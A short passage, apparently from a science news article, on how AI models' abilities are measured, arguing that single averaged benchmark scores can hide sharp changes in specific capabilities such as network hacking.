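The critics are more concerned with what a particular model can do. Krakauer would focus less on general intelligence and more on how many separate dimensions AI abilities have. Morris and colleagues, who want developers to publish profiles, accept that a single value is useful for testing hypotheses. They also suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with the one users experience, since users may not know how to get the model to do what it did in testing.

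Suppose a new model's success rate at breaking into computer networks rises from 20 to 80 percent while its other scores stay the same. A simple average of 41 benchmarks would rise by about 1.5 points. Someone plotting the progress of AI could reasonably ignore so small a change, but anyone deciding whether to release the model would need to know about the increase in its hacking ability.
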